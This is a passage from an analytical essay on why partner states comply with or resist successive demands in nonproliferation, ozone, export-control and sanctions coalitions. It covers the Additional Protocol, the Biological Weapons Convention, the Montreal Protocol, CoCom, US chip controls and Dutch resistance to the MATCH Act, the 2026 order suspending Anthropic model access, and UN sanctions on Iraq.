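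The important holdouts from the IAEA's Additional Protocol are a few states with nuclear industries or dangerous neighbours. Brazil and Argentina check each other's plants through a joint agency and regard that as sufficient. Egypt has long declined further commitments while Israel remains outside the NPT. Syria has also refused, and Algeria signed in 2018 but has not brought its protocol into force. Iran signed in 2003 and stopped applying the protocol a few years later, and the dispute over this became part of the sanctions campaign against it.

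Brazil gives a reason that comes close to fatigue. Under the NPT, most states forswear nuclear weapons, the five recognised nuclear powers pursue disarmament, and everyone may use nuclear energy peacefully. UPI's *Brazil And Additional Protocol* (2005) reported a senior Brazilian minister as saying that Brazil would consider the Additional Protocol in light of that year's NPT review conference, from which it expected concrete commitments to disarm. The conference failed. Carnegie Endowment (2016) found that many South American countries still cited slow disarmament as a main reason to hesitate over further commitments. They complain that they have met repeated demands while the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain.

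It is impossible to tell Brazil's complaint about disarmament from plain fatigue, since the promised disarmament never came. Brazil also has a uranium enrichment industry and a programme to build a nuclear-powered submarine, so it has secrets to protect from wider inspections, and complaining about disarmament is a respectable way to refuse them.

Some suppliers tried to make the protocol compulsory indirectly, by selling enrichment and reprocessing technology only to states that had adopted it. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa objected. Hibbs (2010), in *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol*, warned that exempting Argentina and Brazil would undermine the protocol as a global standard. The suppliers again needed consensus, so the rule they adopted in 2011, after seven years of talks, lets a regional inspection arrangement, which Argentina and Brazil already had, stand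 in for the protocol.

### The 2026 review conference

NPT members review the treaty about every five years and try to adopt a joint document by consensus. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail. The conference president issued four drafts seeking wording that everyone could accept, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The last draft dropped the first draft's criticism of states that modernise and expand their arsenals, its call for a successor to the New START treaty and its references to North Korea. Even this weaker text failed, because members could not agree on a paragraph about Iran. The president then tried to save an agreement on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear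 disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

The drafters weakened the demands on nuclear powers, but the talks failed over a different issue. The treaty and every safeguards agreement remain in force, so the failure stalled new commitments without loosening existing ones.

The states without nuclear weapons have also had less leverage since 1995. The treaty ran for 25 years, after which members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent in return for promises that included a stronger review process and progress on disarmament. Lockwood and Thomas's model predicts trouble here, because a partner that has made its last irreversible concession has nothing left to withhold. Short of leaving the treaty, states that feel cheated can refuse only new commitments, such as the Additional Protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers in May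 that it was wrong to assume other states would meet their obligations if the powers neglected theirs.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating a ban on biological weapons separately from one on chemical weapons, which armies valued more and would be slower to give up. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969. Once the Soviet Union agreed to separate the two subjects, the Biological Weapons Convention followed quickly, opening for signature in April 1972 and entering into force in 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto.

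The Soviet Union expanded its secret weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Moscow blamed on tainted meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. As doubts grew, members adopted the mild demand that from 1987 they exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but in most years fewer than half of them did.

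The end of the Cold War and the discoveries in Iraq made a stronger demand possible. In 1992 and 1993, government experts studied 21 ways of checking compliance, and in 1995 a negotiating group began work on a binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had circulated a complete text of about 200 pages. It would require states to declare their relevant facilities, accept occasional visits to them and submit to investigations if other states suspected a breach.

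On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and any revision of it. American negotiators argued that cheats could easily evade the visits, which would also expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States that autumn. In December, on the last day of a review conference, Washington proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year and resumed with a programme of annual discussions. The biological attack on the lead state's own territory did not revive the protocol, because American officials did not think the protocol would have prevented it.

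The Bush administration had taken office six months earlier, but the change of government explains only part of the refusal. The Clinton administration had supported a protocol in public while its agencies fought over the visits, which American drug companies opposed. Several developing countries wanted the Australia Group's export controls lifted in return. By 2001 the United States had accepted hardly any demands under the convention beyond the yearly reports, so fatigue from earlier demands can't explain the refusal.

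Members tried again in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention by the end of 2025. In December 2024 the group nearly created two new bodies, for scientific advice and for technical cooperation, but did not reach consensus. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of AI. At the start of 2026 the convention still had no inspectors, and members had not agreed on a plan to appoint any. Their next review conference is due no later than 2027.

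### Did the weak first step make inspection harder?

A critic of the 1972 treaty could argue that it spoiled the chance of a better one. Once governments had banned the weapons on paper, they had less reason to push for inspections, and states that had already given up their weapons had nothing left to offer in exchange. The biotechnology industry, tiny in 1972, had become a wealthy opponent of inspections by 2001. In the trade models, early steps shrink the industries that resist later ones, but in this case the opposition grew while the coalition waited.

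Negotiators on chemical weapons refused to settle for a ban without inspection. In 1993 they obtained the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has routine inspections of industry and a permanent inspectorate. But this took two decades, during which Iraq used poison gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population. Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect than biological ones, because armies need them by the tonne, while a laboratory can destroy a batch of bacteria and grow a new one from a vial.

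The Soviet Union did not accept intrusive inspections on its territory until the later 1980s, so insisting on them in 1972 would almost certainly have meant no Biological Weapons Convention. A weak start did not prevent tightening elsewhere: standard nuclear safeguards began by checking only what states declared, and most members have since accepted the stricter Additional Protocol. The 1972 treaty probably did some harm by letting governments treat the subject as closed and by leaving every later change to consensus. But the difficulty of inspecting biology and the objections of the largest biotechnology industry look like stronger causes of the failure to add inspections in 2001, and negotiators would have faced both whatever the first treaty had said.

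### Ozone: from half to nothing

The Montreal Protocol also started weaker than its advocates wanted. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In later talks, the United States wanted to eliminate almost all CFCs, while the European Community preferred to cap production. Negotiators settled on a freeze, then a 20 percent cut that would grow to 50 percent by 1998, and governments signed the protocol in Montreal in September 1987.

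The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986, so no early signatory had to make cuts while most of the market stayed outside. It entered into force in January 1989.

| Step | What members agreed |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Cut the main CFCs by 50 percent by 1998 |
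| London, 1990 | End CFCs by 2000, with a fund for poorer states |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Bring the date forward to 1996 and add limits on substitutes that also damage ozone |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), later substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, by 80 to 85 percent by the 2040s |

The dates in the table apply to richer countries, except in the last row. The change from a 50 percent cut to a complete phase-out took less than three years, and a normal treaty amendment would probably not have been that fast. The 1987 text lets members make an "adjustment" to the limits on any chemical already on the list. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide. Since 1990 that majority must include most of the richer members and most of the poorer ones. The new limit binds every member about six months after official notice, without ratification,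 so a government that objects must comply or leave. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

Members have in practice adjusted the limits by consensus, but a holdout has less leverage when everyone knows that a majority could act without it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no majority vote to fall back on.

The Montreal Protocol requires members to review its limits at least every four years, based on reports from panels of scientists, engineers and economists. These scheduled reviews let members reconsider the limits without waiting for a disaster. In March 1988 a separate panel led by NASA concluded that CFCs were already thinning the ozone layer well beyond Antarctica. Within days DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making them.

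From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing CFCs from non-members, and they later extended the ban to goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. South Korea, which exported such goods, joined in 1992. The bans penalized states that stayed out, as Nordhaus's climate clubs would.

The Montreal Protocol let poorer states delay each cut by ten years if they used little of the controlled chemicals per person. China and India still stayed out in 1987, and their growing demand could have cancelled the cuts that others made. At their 1990 meeting in London, members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals in poorer states. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and promised $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion for projects.

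The Kigali Amendment took longer. Island states and North American governments began proposing limits on HFCs in 2009, and members took seven years to agree. American producers lobbied for the limits because they had the next generation of coolants ready to sell, although domestic fatigue might have been expected among refrigeration companies that had already replaced two generations of chemicals. Developing countries resisted more, so negotiators gave them two sets of later deadlines, the second for India, Pakistan and several Gulf states. The United States Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

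Members have also largely kept their commitments. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

### Why ozone may be an easy case

For most uses of CFCs, companies found another chemical at a tolerable price. A handful of large firms made most of the world's CFCs, and those with substitutes gained when the rules shut down the old product. Between one step and the next, their interests shifted toward tighter limits, as a coalition needs. Downs and his co-authors considered the early cuts shallow because states had mostly made them before ratifying, but firms may have moved early because they expected the limits to tighten.

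The United States also had reason to act whatever other states did. In 1987 the US government estimated that the benefits of halving CFC use, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be many times the cost. Few export controls benefit the lead state so much when others refuse to join. Also, while continuing to make CFCs brought a state some sales, secretly keeping a biological or nuclear weapon may give it an advantage over its neighbours that no fund could match.

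O'Brien and Gowan (2012), in *What Makes International Agreements Work*, stress the protocol's narrow focus on one large problem, and observe that agreements covering many subjects often require little of anyone. But a narrow focus did not prevent delays in ending the use of methyl bromide, a soil fumigant with poorer substitutes than CFCs had. Richer members had agreed to end ordinary uses by 2005. American strawberry and tomato growers said that nothing else worked as well, and the United States obtained exemptions for that year of more than a third of its 1991 baseline. Most of them took more than a decade to wind down. The fund, the panels and the voting rules were the same as for CFCs, which suggests that the delay came from the higher cost of giving up methyl bromide.

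### Triggers, payments and voting rules

| | Events before a tighter rule | What partners received | How members adopt the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | India's test in 1974, Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 | Competitors held to the same terms | Consensus |
| Additional Protocol | Iraq's hidden programme | Little beyond the NPT's older promises | Each state chooses |
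| Biological weapons | Iraq and the end of the Cold War opened talks, without result | A promise of scientific exchange | Consensus |
| Ozone | The Antarctic hole, then regular scientific reports | Money, extra time and access to members' markets | A qualified majority for listed chemicals, ratification for new ones |

Shocks had the most effect when a proposal was ready and the main objection to it had gone. India's 1974 test led to a new suppliers' group within a year, but it did not persuade France to accept full-scope safeguards. By 1991 France had changed its mind and the problem was familiar, and the suppliers finished in about a year. The anthrax letters came just after the US government had rejected the available proposal on its merits. A coalition can't choose when shocks happen, but it can keep drafts ready, and the suppliers had no forum for doing that between 1977 and 1991.

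Of the three regimes, only ozone gave partners specific, scheduled payments for specific obligations, and its partners also met the most successive demands. This counts against the idea that repeated requests exhaust partners regardless of terms. It is weak evidence that payments would help the nuclear and biological agreements, because the ozone fund had to cover just the modest cost of changing a chemical. Most partners in the nuclear agreements want disarmament, which would require the nuclear powers to give up a good deal more.

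Rules that made agreements hard to change preserved their weaknesses as well as their strengths. Consensus protected both the ban on biological weapons and its lack of inspectors, and both India's exemption and the rule it weakened. The ozone members made their limits easier to change. The protocol allows adjustments in either direction, but members have used them almost entirely to tighten the limits, probably because producers who had paid for substitutes did not want the old chemicals back.

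## Export-control coalitions: CoCom and the chip controls on China

CoCom, the Western committee that controlled exports to communist states from 1949 to 1994, decided by unanimity, as the four supplier groups do today. Any member could therefore block a new restriction. But a strict member could also block another member's sale of a listed item, because such exceptions needed everyone's consent.

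This veto depended on members' willingness to respect it, because CoCom had no treaty. Its members (the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan, and later Spain and Australia) treated it as a gentlemen's agreement, partly because several governments preferred not to advertise that they discriminated against Soviet trade. A government that lost patience could license the sale anyway.

### Shorter lists in the 1950s

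CoCom's lists were longest during the Korean War, when Washington had the most leverage. Western Europe relied on American aid, and the US Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to any country that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Presidents granted waivers instead of ending any country's aid.

After the armistice of 1953, Britain pressed for shorter lists. In August 1954 members cut the number of embargoed items from about 260 to about 170, and in 1958 they cut it to about 120.

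In 1952, members had also accepted a stricter list for China, which barred some 200 items that they could sell to the Soviet Union. Once the fighting in Korea stopped, British officials saw little sense in this list, because China could order the same goods through Moscow and British merchants in Hong Kong were losing business. In May 1957, after talks with Washington failed, Britain announced that it would apply the same controls to China as to the Soviet Union. Most of the other members followed, while the United States kept its total embargo on China until 1971.

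Partners dropped the stricter China list a few years after accepting it, probably because circumstances had changed rather than because they had tired of CoCom's demands. The war that had prompted the list was over, and so was most of the American aid. Britain also kept to the Soviet list after 1957. A government tired of CoCom's demands in general would have had little reason to drop only the China list.

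In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) reassess CoCom for its lessons about China. They think it worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members had settled on a narrow embargo of militarily significant goods. Conditions favoured cooperation because Soviet troops stood in the middle of Europe, the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 percent of members' trade, and CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once, so no member's exporters had to stop selling before their rivals did.

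They mainly warn that control lists grow, which weakens enforcement and encourages partners to defect. They identify three pressures on Washington to expand the lists: almost any advanced product can look dangerous because civilian industry supports military power, presidents are tempted to use controls to punish other kinds of bad behaviour, and politicians compete to look tough. All three pressures are real, but the cuts of the 1950s show that the lists could also shrink when the threat eased and partners pushed back.

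During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom members weakened the rules through exceptions, which rose into the thousands each year. The United States, the lead state, set the example, and as it asked for more exceptions, the other members did too. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved Soviet missile guidance.

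### Afghanistan, the pipeline and the milling machines

CoCom responded quickly to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 by no longer approving exceptions for the Soviet Union. This required little new law from America's partners, since it only enforced a list they had already accepted. They were less receptive to American proposals to extend the list to industrial know-how and ordinary personal computers.

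In December 1981 Poland's government declared martial law, and Washington banned American firms from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 it extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign companies that made American designs under licence. The pipeline equipment was not on CoCom's list. John Brown, a Scottish engineering company, had an order for turbines worth about £100 million, and Britain was in a deep recession. The United States offered its allies nothing in return, and had itself resumed grain sales to the Soviet Union.

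Margaret Thatcher, usually Reagan's closest ally, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to honour their contracts. Washington penalized several of the companies, then lifted the sanctions in November 1982 in return for allied promises to study East–West trade together.

CoCom survived the quarrel. In July 1984 its members agreed on new rules for computers and telephone equipment. The rules tightened controls on the more powerful machines and lifted them on some of the simplest. The partners that had defied an American order in 1982 accepted this stricter list after negotiating it in the committee.

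CoCom also had a problem with cheating. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied equipment to control them. The machines helped a Leningrad shipyard make quieter submarine propellers. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet approaches but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. France later said that its machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway. Toshiba's breach fits Drezner's account of backsliding, in which members give way because they think others already have.

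The affair became public in 1987. The US Congress barred the two firms responsible from the American market for three years, and Japan lengthened prison terms for illegal exports and hired more licensing staff. Partners that had enforced the rules laxly for years became stricter within months, under the threat of losing American customers.

After communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, CoCom's members cut the list sharply, and in March 1994 they closed the committee. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and no designated target countries. Members share a control list, but each decides for itself what to license, so one can sell what another has just refused to sell. Under CoCom, France had needed American consent to sell a listed machine to Moscow.

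### Chips and the machines that make them

Wassenaar was a poor tool against China, since many members did not regard China as a threat and Russia could block changes to its control list. From 2018 Washington worked through its own law and private talks with the few countries that matter most in chipmaking. The most important is the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced type of machine for printing circuits on chips. In 2019, at American urging, the Dutch government withheld a licence to ship one of these machines to China, and it has not granted one since.

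In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of advanced AI chips and of American equipment for making advanced chips, without waiting for its allies. American firms bore the first losses, and the toolmaker Lam Research told investors to expect $2 billion to $2.5 billion less in sales in 2023. Washington gave Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan waivers to keep supplying their factories in China. Martin's work on sanctions recommends this approach of going first at a visible cost to one's own industry.

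In January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow the United States. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July. In September the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's newer immersion machines, the second most advanced type. Neither government named China. The decision was controversial in Tokyo, where some policymakers and industry leaders feared provoking Beijing (Park 2026, *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*). China soon restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

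Yet sales to China rose as Chinese chipmakers bought whatever they still could before the rules tightened. China's share of ASML's machine sales went from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023 and 49 percent in early 2024. The allies had received no public side payment and hadn't needed one. Their compliance in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a demand that cut their sales.

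In October 2023 the United States claimed control over foreign lithography machines with any American content if they were going to certain advanced Chinese factories. This covered two older ASML models that the Dutch rule had left unrestricted. In September 2024 the Netherlands put both models under its own licensing. The change mainly moved the decision from Washington to The Hague, so it was less of a further Dutch concession than it appeared. ASML said it would not affect its financial forecasts, since the company already needed an American licence.

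Lithography machines need constant maintenance, which ASML sells along with the machines. In 2024 the United States asked ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron to stop servicing equipment in China, and warned that it might use its most severe trade restrictions if they didn't. The second Trump administration renewed the request in 2025. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan adopted a general ban. A ban would have forced ASML to break contracts, and the United States offered no compensation for the loss.

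In December 2024, the United States extended its export controls on China to 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The new rules also brought foreign-made tools under American jurisdiction, in some cases because a tool contained a single American chip. But they exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose own controls Washington considered adequate. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel got no exemption. Samsung stood to lose Chinese customers for its memory, and the American toolmaker Applied Materials expected to lose about $400 million in sales in its 2025 financial year. The exemption was the clearest reward any partner had received for complying earlier, though it only spared them restrictions that Washington had just created.

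A month later the outgoing Biden administration announced another reward. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given 18 close allies almost unrestricted access to American AI chips and limited most other countries' access. Industry and many partners protested, including allies left out of the top group. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

**The American easing of 2025.** In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. By August Washington was allowing the sales again, reportedly in exchange for Chinese relief on critical minerals, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump also approved sales of the more powerful H200, for a 25 percent share. The partners received nothing from these deals, although their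 firms were still restricting their own exports. In December, however, the United States also launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly states that cooperate on AI supply chains.

Another US reversal hurt the Netherlands. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklist. The new rule threatened Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, and US officials had told the Dutch government that the company would probably need a new chief executive to be exempted. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia, citing poor management. China blocked exports of the company's chips, and Honda had to halt production in Mexico. By mid-November the United States had suspended its ownership rule for a year as part of a truce with China, and the Dutch had suspended their order on Nexperia.

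Chinese companies could legally use data centres abroad to rent computing power that they could not have bought. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule to close this route. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small share of a modern data centre. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies at that scale have 90 days to get a licence.

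The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. Local operators therefore face a licensing burden that their American competitors in those countries avoid. Washington formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time, but it had not been enforcing it.

### The bill that would set allies a deadline

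Congress is considering a much larger demand. The House's *MATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, would direct the administration to ask allied supplier governments for countrywide controls on key chipmaking equipment. The office of Senator Kim, one of the bill's Senate sponsors, says it would also end servicing at all facilities run by five Chinese chip companies, including Huawei and SMIC. If allies can't show progress within 150 days, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on their firms' products itself.

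The Netherlands would probably bear the largest cost. The bill would ban exports of all immersion machines to China, according to van Gerven (2026), in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at 27 percent. A Dutch member of parliament cited 33 percent, probably counting only machines and not servicing. ASML expected the share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026. At 2025 sales levels, that would be about €6.5 billion a year, though ASML could probably keep some of it by selling simpler machines.

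The bill offers the Netherlands no compensation. Its supporters argue that common rules would let American and allied toolmakers compete on equal terms, but this would mostly benefit the American ones, which already face the stricter rules.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, set out the government's objections in May in written answers, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026). He said the Netherlands shared its partners' security concerns and had acted on them, but took a "surgical" approach, judging each licence application on its merits. He also said each country was responsible for its own law. In June he raised these objections with the US commerce secretary and members of Congress.

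By November Sjoerdsma was blunter. Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, reports that he told parliament the MATCH Act went "way too far" and that he would ask the US administration not to enforce it if it passed. According to *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, ten Dutch lawmakers proposed that the government ask the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's reach outside the US. Sjoerdsma's first priority was to keep the MATCH Act out of the annual US defence bill.

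*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export measures to that defence bill. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It requires nothing of allies, and might reassure them, because a president can trade away a Commerce Department ban more easily than one Congress has written into law.

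### Tired, frightened or let down

There are three main explanations for how the allies have responded. Repeated American demands may have worn them out. They may have complied only because they feared extraterritorial rules, which are American rules that apply abroad. Or American reversals may have weakened each new request more than the repeated demands did. The Dutch record allows a rough comparison of these explanations.

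| Request | American threat | Recent American easing | Dutch response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer immersion machines, 2023 | In the background | None | Licensing from September 2023 |
| Older immersion machines, 2023–24 | American rule already in force | None | Own licensing from September 2024 |
| Servicing, 2024–25 | Explicit | H20 sales allowed from mid-2025 | No general ban |
| Nexperia's management, 2025 | Restrictions on the company | H20 sales allowed weeks earlier | Took control, then suspended the order |
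| MATCH Act, 2026 | A 150-day deadline | H200 sales allowed, ownership rule suspended | Open opposition |

Fear best explains the first two responses. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to limit exports only "under significant duress", and spoke of American "hammers in the background". ASML's machines depend on American parts that it can't replace quickly, including light sources made in San Diego. In 1982 the European companies were in a stronger position, because many of the American turbine parts had already arrived and a French firm could make more under licence. This difference may explain why a similar threat failed in 1982 but worked on the Netherlands.

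Open opposition to the MATCH Act is harder to explain by fear, because the threat has never been more explicit. But protest carries little risk while the bill is not law. The Dutch government also criticized American restrictions in 2023 and then adopted its own. If the bill passes, what the Dutch government does when the 150 days run out will be better evidence than anything it has said so far.

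The growing number of requests and the sharper Dutch tone suggest fatigue, but the requests also became more demanding. In 2023 the Netherlands deliberately left its older machines out of its export rule, so it would probably have refused the MATCH Act's terms that year as well. Other allies' refusals also follow economic cost more closely than the number of earlier requests. Japan resisted when Washington asked it to restrict chemicals, a major Japanese export. South Korea, which sells a great deal to China and has large factories there, has passed no chip controls of its own, although its firms obey the American ones. It was reluctant from the start, before it had received many requests.

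The Dutch cabinet also changed in early 2026, but earlier cabinets had raised the same objection to foreign rules. The government may also be holding back concessions for a later bargain, like the forward manipulation described in the trade models. Its public statements are not enough to tell these motives apart.

American officials and analysts tend to stress reversals in American policy. In August 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China* covered a trade war game run by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Emily Kilcrease, who directs its economic programme, said that the teams playing other countries "froze" their efforts to depend less on China once the American team put a trade deal first. She added that Japan and the Netherlands, after years of American requests, had to ask how long the American position would last.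 This is suggestive, but the players were not governments and had no exporters to answer to.

The order of events at Nexperia counts against a simple version of this claim. The Dutch government acted only weeks after Washington had resumed H20 sales, so that reversal had not made it unwilling to take a step that could harm its own interests. What followed may have done more damage. China retaliated against the Netherlands, and the United States then suspended the rule that had helped prompt the Dutch action. If reversals matter, they should matter most when a partner has already suffered for following the lead state.

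Reversals also encourage partners to wait, because a partner that expects the lead state to change course has little reason to change its own law first. The White House has been easing controls to protect its truce with China while Congress drafts tougher ones, and Sjoerdsma's plan to ask the administration not to enforce the MATCH Act would exploit that division.

A more mundane obstacle, according to CSIS, is that the Commerce Department has lost many of the officials who negotiated the earlier agreements and has cut back travel to Wassenaar meetings. Japan and the Netherlands both imposed controls beyond the Wassenaar list in 2023, so CSIS overstates the problem when it writes that neither can do so on its own. But new controls would still take each of them months of legal work. A 150-day deadline leaves little time for that, and missing it would look like refusal.

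The evidence so far supports fear as the main reason for compliance and rising cost as the main reason for resistance. Reversals have probably made resistance easier to justify. Fatigue in the strict sense may also exist, but it isn't needed to explain the Dutch record.

### The order to withdraw two AI models

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls directly to frontier AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic then shut off both models for every customer to ensure compliance. The government cited national security but did not publish the order. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, and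 Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The order asked nothing of allied governments, but it cut off their citizens and companies from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models without warning. Two Dutch members of parliament asked their government how dependent the Netherlands was on American AI. The state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), replied on 31 August in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* that the government had received no advance notice, that the Netherlands depends on American suppliers for the most advanced AI, and that no European model matched Fable or Mythos.

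But Aerdts said the government expected an export ban on a single model to do little direct harm to Dutch competitiveness, because enough other good models were available, including open ones that came close to the best. The government warned that similar decisions might hurt more in future, and that companies without access to frontier models might eventually be less able to find and fix flaws in their own software. It also advised caution about relying on a non-European supplier's model for that work. It aimed to build up European AI and, until that succeeded, to secure access to foreign models together with EU partners and other like-minded middle powers.

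Access to frontier AI is one of the few benefits that the United States could reserve for allies that accept further controls. It would be a valuable inducement because no other ally has models as capable. After June 2026, however, a partner has to value the offer less because Washington might withdraw access again, possibly for reasons unrelated to the partner's conduct. The Dutch reply also suggests that the offer is worth less if open models stay only a few months behind the best, since allies can then get much of the benefit without agreeing to anything.

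## Sanctions coalitions against Iraq, Iran and Russia

The United States made its chip requests to a few governments in private, so outsiders have to guess how willing each one was. Sanctions that pass through the United Nations or the European Union leave a better record, because members approve each measure together on a known date. A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States), and it can bind every UN member. New EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 governments.

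A government's vote for a measure doesn't show that its customs officers enforced it. Governments can lose interest in new measures while still enforcing old ones, or keep voting for measures they enforce badly.

### Iraq: an embargo with no end date

In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq. The embargo was expensive for nearby countries, and the United States, which led the coalition, arranged compensation for some of them. It forgave about $7 billion of Egypt's military debt, and other donors gave billions more to Egypt, Turkey and Jordan. After the war, the Council made lifting the embargo conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles.

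| Date | Resolution | Main content | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1990 | 661 | Trade embargo | 13–0–2 |
| April 1991 | 687 | Ties the end of the oil embargo to disarmament | 12–1–2 |
| April 1995 | 986 | Lets Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine | 15–0 |
| October 1997 | 1134 | Threatens a travel ban on Iraqi officials | 10–0–5 |
| November 1997 | 1137 | Imposes the travel ban | 15–0 |
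| December 1999 | 1284 | Creates a new inspection body and offers to suspend sanctions | 11–0–4 |
| May 2002 | 1409 | Limits import reviews to a list of goods | 15–0 |

China, France and Russia voted for the 1991 resolution but abstained in October 1997 and again in 1999, partly for financial reasons. Iraq owed Russia billions of dollars, and French and Russian oil companies had negotiated for fields that they couldn't develop under the embargo. Public opinion had also turned against the sanctions. In 1999 UNICEF reported that child mortality had more than doubled in the parts of Iraq under government control. Later surveys found no such rise, and researchers concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the figures, but few people had reason to doubt them at the time.

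The end goal had also become unclear. Resolution 687 required Iraq to disarm, but President Clinton said in November 1997 that sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as [Saddam Hussein] lasts". The embargo had no expiry date and only the Council could end it, so the United States could use its veto to keep it in force whatever Iraq did. The 1999 resolution allowed sanctions to be suspended for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with inspectors. Russia and France thought the conditions were too vague, and Iraq refused to let the inspectors in.

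A trigger event could still unite the Council. In October 1997, five members abstained on a resolution that only threatened a travel ban. Days later, Iraq ordered the American inspectors to leave, and within three weeks all fifteen members voted to impose the ban.

Enforcement was already weak by then. Jordan had bought Iraqi oil since 1991 with the knowledge of the UN sanctions committee, Turkey tolerated a large trade by truck, and Syria reopened a pipeline in late 2000. A UN inquiry led by Paul Volcker later found that more than 2,000 companies had paid Iraq kickbacks or illegal surcharges under the oil-for-food programme.

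### Whether a shorter list restored the coalition

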